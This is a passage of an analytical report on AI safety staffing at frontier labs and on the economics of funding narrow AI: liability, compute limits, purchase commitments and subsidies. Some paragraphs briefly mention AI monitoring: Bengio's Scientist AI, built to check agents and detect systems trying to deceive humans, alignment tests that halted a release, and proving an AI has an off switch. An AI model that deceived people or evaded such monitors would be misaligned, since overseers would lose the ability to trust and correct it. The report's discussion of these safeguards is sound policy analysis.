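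The business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at the four leading labs, about 3% of their employees, including 119 at Anthropic. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and its count included temporary fellows and people who report security flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint that the estimates were too low but would not give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be only about a tenth of the labs' staff.

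### Should safety researchers leave?

Many safety researchers work at general-purpose labs because the models are there. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged them to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. A better filter, for example, may protect the public but also let a lab release a model it would otherwise have held back.

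Bengio is recruiting as well as giving advice, because he wants some of these people to join LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he says it lacks time and people.

Other people think insiders can still change the labs. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder. He wants staff to object from inside, and sometimes to quit publicly. This pressure would be weaker if everyone likely to object had already left.

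Insiders can also find problems before a model comes out. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Outsiders could not have run those tests without OpenAI's permission.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has stayed even though he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. A month before Bengio's article, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). Someone who believes this has a good reason to work on alignment at a company that has the models, but also a good reason not to help a company build the next model.

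Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, writes that Benton wants companies to report accidents and near-misses and to accept independent checks. METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026, so outsiders can do some of this work.

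*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that safety rules fail when staff don't care what the rules are for. This gives careful people a reason to stay, but one senior person may not be able to fix a company's culture. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because he thought its culture was not nearly careful enough.

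Whether it is better to stay at a lab or leave probably depends on the job. Suppose a lab replaces a departing safety researcher with someone 80% as good, and so loses a fifth of the work's value. Leaving does more good than staying if the researcher is half as productive outside, but less if the work depends on the lab's own models and the researcher is only a tenth as productive without them. This assumes the work is equally valuable in both places, which Bengio would dispute.

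Coxon's job was to train new models, so the case for staying to do safety research was weaker for him. If all 373 people Glass.ai counted left for independent groups, the labs would lose about 3% of their staff and the field outside the labs would grow by roughly a third.

### What can employers of narrow AI offer?

Many AI specialists already know about medicine. Stanford HAI reports that healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisations of AI authors and inventors, and account for 10% or more of them in several countries.

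Demand for AI skills is growing outside software companies too. In 2025 these skills appeared in 6.5% of American job adverts in professional, scientific and technical services, up from 4.4% a year earlier. The share was 13.2% in the information sector, which includes many software companies.

Job adverts don't show whom employers fail to hire, and hospitals and drug companies rarely publish the offers that candidates turn down, so it is hard to tell how many people they lose to general-purpose labs. The pay figures suggest that they would struggle to outbid those labs for someone who can improve the training of large models, but they may not need that person. A hospital can offer an imaging specialist patient scans and doctors who can judge the results, both of which may be more useful than another thousand chips.

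People who want to work on a narrow problem with a large computing budget can sometimes do so at a general-purpose company. The teams that built AlphaFold and GraphCast, for example, worked at Google DeepMind.

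## When do narrow systems attract money, and what would bring them more?

Narrow AI companies can raise billions of dollars, usually by showing investors a result they can measure or a customer who already pays. These five raised money in 2026 or were trying to:

| Company | Product | Money raised or sought in 2026 | Who pays | Best evidence for investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Self-driving taxis | $16 billion in shares and a $5 billion loan | Passengers | Paid rides and crash records |
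| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | $7.1 billion | Drug companies | Accurate predictions about molecules |
| Harvey | Legal assistant | $750 million | Law firms and legal departments | Fast-growing revenue |
| OpenEvidence | Medical search | More than $250 million | Advertisers | Heavy use by doctors |
| Physical Intelligence | Models that control robots | At least $1 billion, still in talks | Nobody yet | One model that adapts to many robots |

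### Taxis and medicines

Waymo has the evidence that sellers of safety tools usually lack, because crashes are common enough to count and human drivers provide a comparison. By early 2026 its cars had driven 127 million miles on their own, with 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise*. The figures come from Waymo, and federal investigators were looking into a car that had hit a child near a school. Passengers were also taking more than 400,000 paid rides a week, so investors could see that people would pay for the service. They put in $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, up from $45 billion in 2024, as Observer's *Waymo Valued at $126B as Co-CEOs Accelerate Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) reports.

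In October Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, puts the interest rate at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, which adds about $260 million a year in interest. The high rate suggests that lenders saw a real risk. But they gain nothing extra if Waymo comes to dominate the taxi business, so they must expect it to earn enough to repay them, unless they are counting on help from Alphabet, its majority owner. Waymo plans to use some of the money to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

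Measurable results can also end a company's funding. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise but stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of Google DeepMind in 2021, has raised billions of dollars with only preclinical results, from before any tests in people. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and, as Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced, another $5 billion in November. The second round alone was almost half the investment Quid recorded for all AI pharmaceutical companies in 2025. In May the company expected its first trials by the end of 2026, a year later than its chief executive had planned, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026).

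Drug companies were paying for Isomorphic Labs' research, but most of the money depended on results. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront in 2024, less than 3% of the possible total, and will pay up to $1.7 billion more if the work succeeds, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Isomorphic also reports that its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest predictions of how proteins bind to drug-like molecules, though nobody outside the company has replicated this. Patents probably matter as much as accuracy, because a company that discovers a drug can stop others from copying it for years and so collect more of the drug's value than most software companies could.

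Alphabet funded Waymo and Isomorphic Labs for years before outsiders invested. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took no outside money until 2020, and Isomorphic had no outside investors until 2025. Few start-ups can go that long without outside investment, so narrow projects that take years to develop may depend on a parent company with large profits from other businesses.

### Lawyers, doctors and advertisers

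The evidence for Harvey is simpler, because lawyers already pay for the product. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports annual recurring revenue of more than $400 million from over 3,000 organisations, or about $130,000 each. Harvey had 1,300 customers in March. Investors valued it in September at about 39 times its revenue, so they are also betting on much more growth.

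Legal technology companies raised more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a handful of them received an outsized share. According to Law360, investors preferred products that do legal work over products for legal research. This fits the argument that completing work is worth more than helping with it.

Harvey still depends on broad training. It made its first legal model, Tenet, by fine-tuning Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. For other tasks, Harvey picks the cheapest model that can do them well.

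OpenEvidence has a good business, but its money comes mainly from companies that advertise to doctors, who rely on its answers and use it for free. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* reports expected advertising revenue of $400 million to $500 million in 2026. Doctors asked 42 million questions in one month, and at that rate each question would bring in between 80 cents and a dollar.

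Investors gave OpenEvidence $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion three months after the Nature Medicine study in which general models beat it, so the result evidently didn't deter them. OpenEvidence has agreements with leading medical journals, and the New York hospital system Mount Sinai has built it into its electronic patient records, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). A general developer could make similar deals, but each one takes time.

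### Narrow companies that become general

In robotics, investors are paying for more generality. Physical Intelligence sells models that other companies can adapt to their own robots. These models have a narrower field of use than a chatbot, but a much broader one than the software for a single factory arm. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) repeats the technical argument for language models: a model with broad physical knowledge needs much less data and effort to learn each new task.

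Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October, nearly double its valuation from earlier in the year, despite having no revenue. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, adds that its competitor Skild AI had passed $100 million in annualised revenue. Walden Robotics raised $300 million in a round that Toyota helped lead. Walden's general-purpose robots already work in a Toyota plant, so Toyota can judge them as a customer before it invests again.

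The coding assistant Cursor shows how a general-purpose AI company can buy a successful narrow one. By the end of April 2026, Cursor had annualised revenue of $3 billion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. But it relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold competing coding tools. SpaceX bought it in August for $60 billion, about twice its valuation in November 2025.

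Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cursor said its deal with SpaceX would give it the computing power to build stronger models. The companies' first joint model covered finance and law as well as coding. The prospect of such a sale can attract investors to narrow start-ups, but it also means some of the best-funded ones will not stay narrow.

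### How existing rules tilt the choice

Medical rules mostly depend on what a product is for. Software sold for reading X-rays usually needs approval as a medical device. A general chatbot usually doesn't need it just because some people ask about their symptoms, as long as the company doesn't market it for diagnosis. In early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration rejected Harrison.ai's petition to loosen the rules and kept its review of AI radiology devices before they go on sale, according to Mondaq's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026).

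OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in April, blaming uncertainty over how regulators would treat AI systems. El Español's *La principal IA de ayuda clínica se apaga en la UE* (2026) quotes Ignacio Hernández Medrano, the founder of a medical AI company, who argues that Europe applies rules for fixed physical devices to software that keeps changing. He would rely more on monitoring after release. That approach could make narrow products cheaper to update, but Epic's sepsis tool is a reason to keep some tests before hospitals use a system on patients.

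General developers face the same rules when they sell a medical product. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* lists ChatGPT for Clinicians among the affected products. Unlike OpenEvidence, which sells only in medicine, OpenAI can also sell its model to other professions. In May, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to delay the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

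EU rules favour narrow systems by placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A company that makes software for reading mammograms has none of these duties. But a general-purpose developer can spread the cost of compliance across many fields. If compliance costs $20 million a year and the model serves 200 fields, the cost is $100,000 per field. If a narrow company has $10 million in annual sales and spends $2 million a year on medical approval, it spends a fifth of its revenue on approval.

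Approval also helps that company, because it reassures hospitals and because any competitor has to go through the same process. Removing the rules could reduce customers' trust in companies that sell narrow systems.

### Liability and limits

People who want to move investment towards narrower or safer AI disagree about what prevents that shift. Aguirre points to externalities, meaning that developers don't pay for much of the harm they might cause. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system lacked one of the three properties or had strong enough safety guarantees. Self-driving cars, which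 are narrow, would face only existing rules.

In the first game with two companies, if a general system carried an expected liability of more than $3 billion a year, a narrow one would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Under Aguirre's rule, though, a developer could keep the generality and give up autonomy instead, perhaps by selling a very capable model that only answers questions. Investment would then stay in general-purpose AI.

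A more serious objection to liability is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is $10 billion a year on average. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so preventing the accident is worth only $100 million a year to its shareholders. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks, and he wants regulation as well.

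Liability has changed what companies develop before, but sometimes it has reduced innovation among a supplier's customers rather than at the supplier. Around 1990, people with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a little Teflon for them. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in implants fell sharply, while patenting of the materials did not change significantly. Similarly, a general developer that feared medical lawsuits might stop supplying its model to a start-up that makes a medical assistant, and carry on building general models.

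Aguirre would also limit the total computation that goes into a model's output, initially to 10^27 operations. This would address rivalry, because no company would fall behind by obeying a limit that applied to all of them. But at least the United States and China would have to agree to it, and he accepts that better algorithms could make the limit too loose. If the limit did keep AI systems to the role of tools, economic growth might be slower, by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year in Sytsma's model.

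The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out most chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found that research on substitutes rose sharply after the agreement. Only a few large companies made the chemicals, just as only a few make advanced AI chips. But the substitutes did nearly the same job as the originals, whereas a set of narrow tools may not replace a general agent as easily.

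### Public money for alternatives

Another view is that the market won't pay for safe AI because the benefits go to everyone. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, depends on funders who accept this view. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). It is developing Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and check the actions of AI agents.

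Scientist AI is closer to tool AI than to narrow AI, since Bengio wants it to speed up science in general. He also says that a system monitoring an agent must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That requirement makes money the main problem, and the whole funding commitment equals about four days of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending.

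LawZero's independence is another concern. It says it is a non-profit to protect itself from "market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. However, governments now provide most of its money.

In the 1990s the publicly funded Human Genome Project raced the company Celera to sequence human DNA, and the public project published its data for anyone to use. The economist Heidi Williams later found that genes Celera had temporarily kept behind restrictions led to less research and fewer products. The public project made a difference, but it cost almost $3 billion, while Celera's cost about $300 million. LawZero, by contrast, has less money than the companies it competes with.

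### Promising to buy

A purchase commitment suits a useful product that lacks a dependable buyer. Suppose a tool for predicting sepsis costs $50 million to develop. The developer sees a 60% chance that it will pass a hospital trial and, if it passes, a two-in-three chance that hospitals will buy $100 million worth. Expected sales are $40 million, so the developer doesn't build it. If a government promises to buy $100 million worth of any tool that passes, expected sales rise to $60 million, which is enough to justify the project. The government pays nothing if the tool fails.

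In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries, and companies went on to supply dozens of these countries. Two of the companies had almost finished their vaccines by then, so the promise probably did more for production than for research. Prizes can help earlier in development. In 2005 the US military research agency DARPA offered $2 million for a desert race between driverless cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team, went on to start the Google project that became Waymo.

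The test would be hard to write. Officials can specify which disease a vaccine must prevent, but they would struggle to define a safe AI system precisely enough for a contract. A general model might also pass the sepsis trial, in which case its developer would get the money. A government that wanted narrow tools would have to require something they can provide more easily than general models can, such as a reliable figure for how often the system fails.

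### Protective technologies first

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones, and slowing the dangerous ones where possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea because the order of inventions can matter a great deal, but investors have little reason to consider it. Aguirre's "Apollo project" in Keep the Future Human would apply the idea to AI by having the US government pay for secure software, security controls built into chips, and ways to prove that an AI system has a working off switch.

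It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, but the method also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A program that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

The approach works better when the safer technology does the same job as the dangerous one. Since 1978 an American programme has developed new fuel for research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. More than 100 of these reactors worldwide have switched fuel or closed.

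### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Governments can't subsidise narrow AI forever, so it matters whether investment would continue after a subsidy ended. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues studied this question for clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, researchers prefer to improve whichever technology is already ahead because it has more customers, so its lead keeps growing. A temporary subsidy can reverse this if it continues until the other technology catches up.

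Suppose general systems have a quality of 100 and narrow ones 60, customers buy whichever is better, and a year of research improves a technology by 10%. If a subsidy moves every researcher to narrow systems, their quality reaches 97 after five years and 106 after six. The subsidy therefore has to last six years to change the direction of research permanently, because researchers will go back to general systems if it stops after five. If general systems keep improving by 5% a year in another country, the subsidy has to last 11 years.

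Solar power is an encouraging example. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for 20 years, which gave panel manufacturers a large market. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and many solar farms now compete without subsidies.

But in the model, a temporary subsidy works only if the two technologies are close substitutes, as solar and coal power are for someone who wants electricity. Many narrow AI products are built on general models and don't replace them. If their makers, like the maker of the medical assistant, pay general-purpose developers $30 of every $100 in sales, $1 billion of extra sales would send those developers $300 million. A subsidy is more likely to redirect research in fields such as weather forecasting, where specialised models already do well without relying on a language model.

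Public data may be a better use of the money. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that scientists began in 1971, and GraphCast was trained on records compiled by the European weather centre. A shared archive of labelled retina photographs, collected with patients' consent, could support similar systems for eye disease, and start-ups could keep using it after the funding ended. Developers of general-purpose AI could train on it too, but specialised training has helped most with this kind of data.
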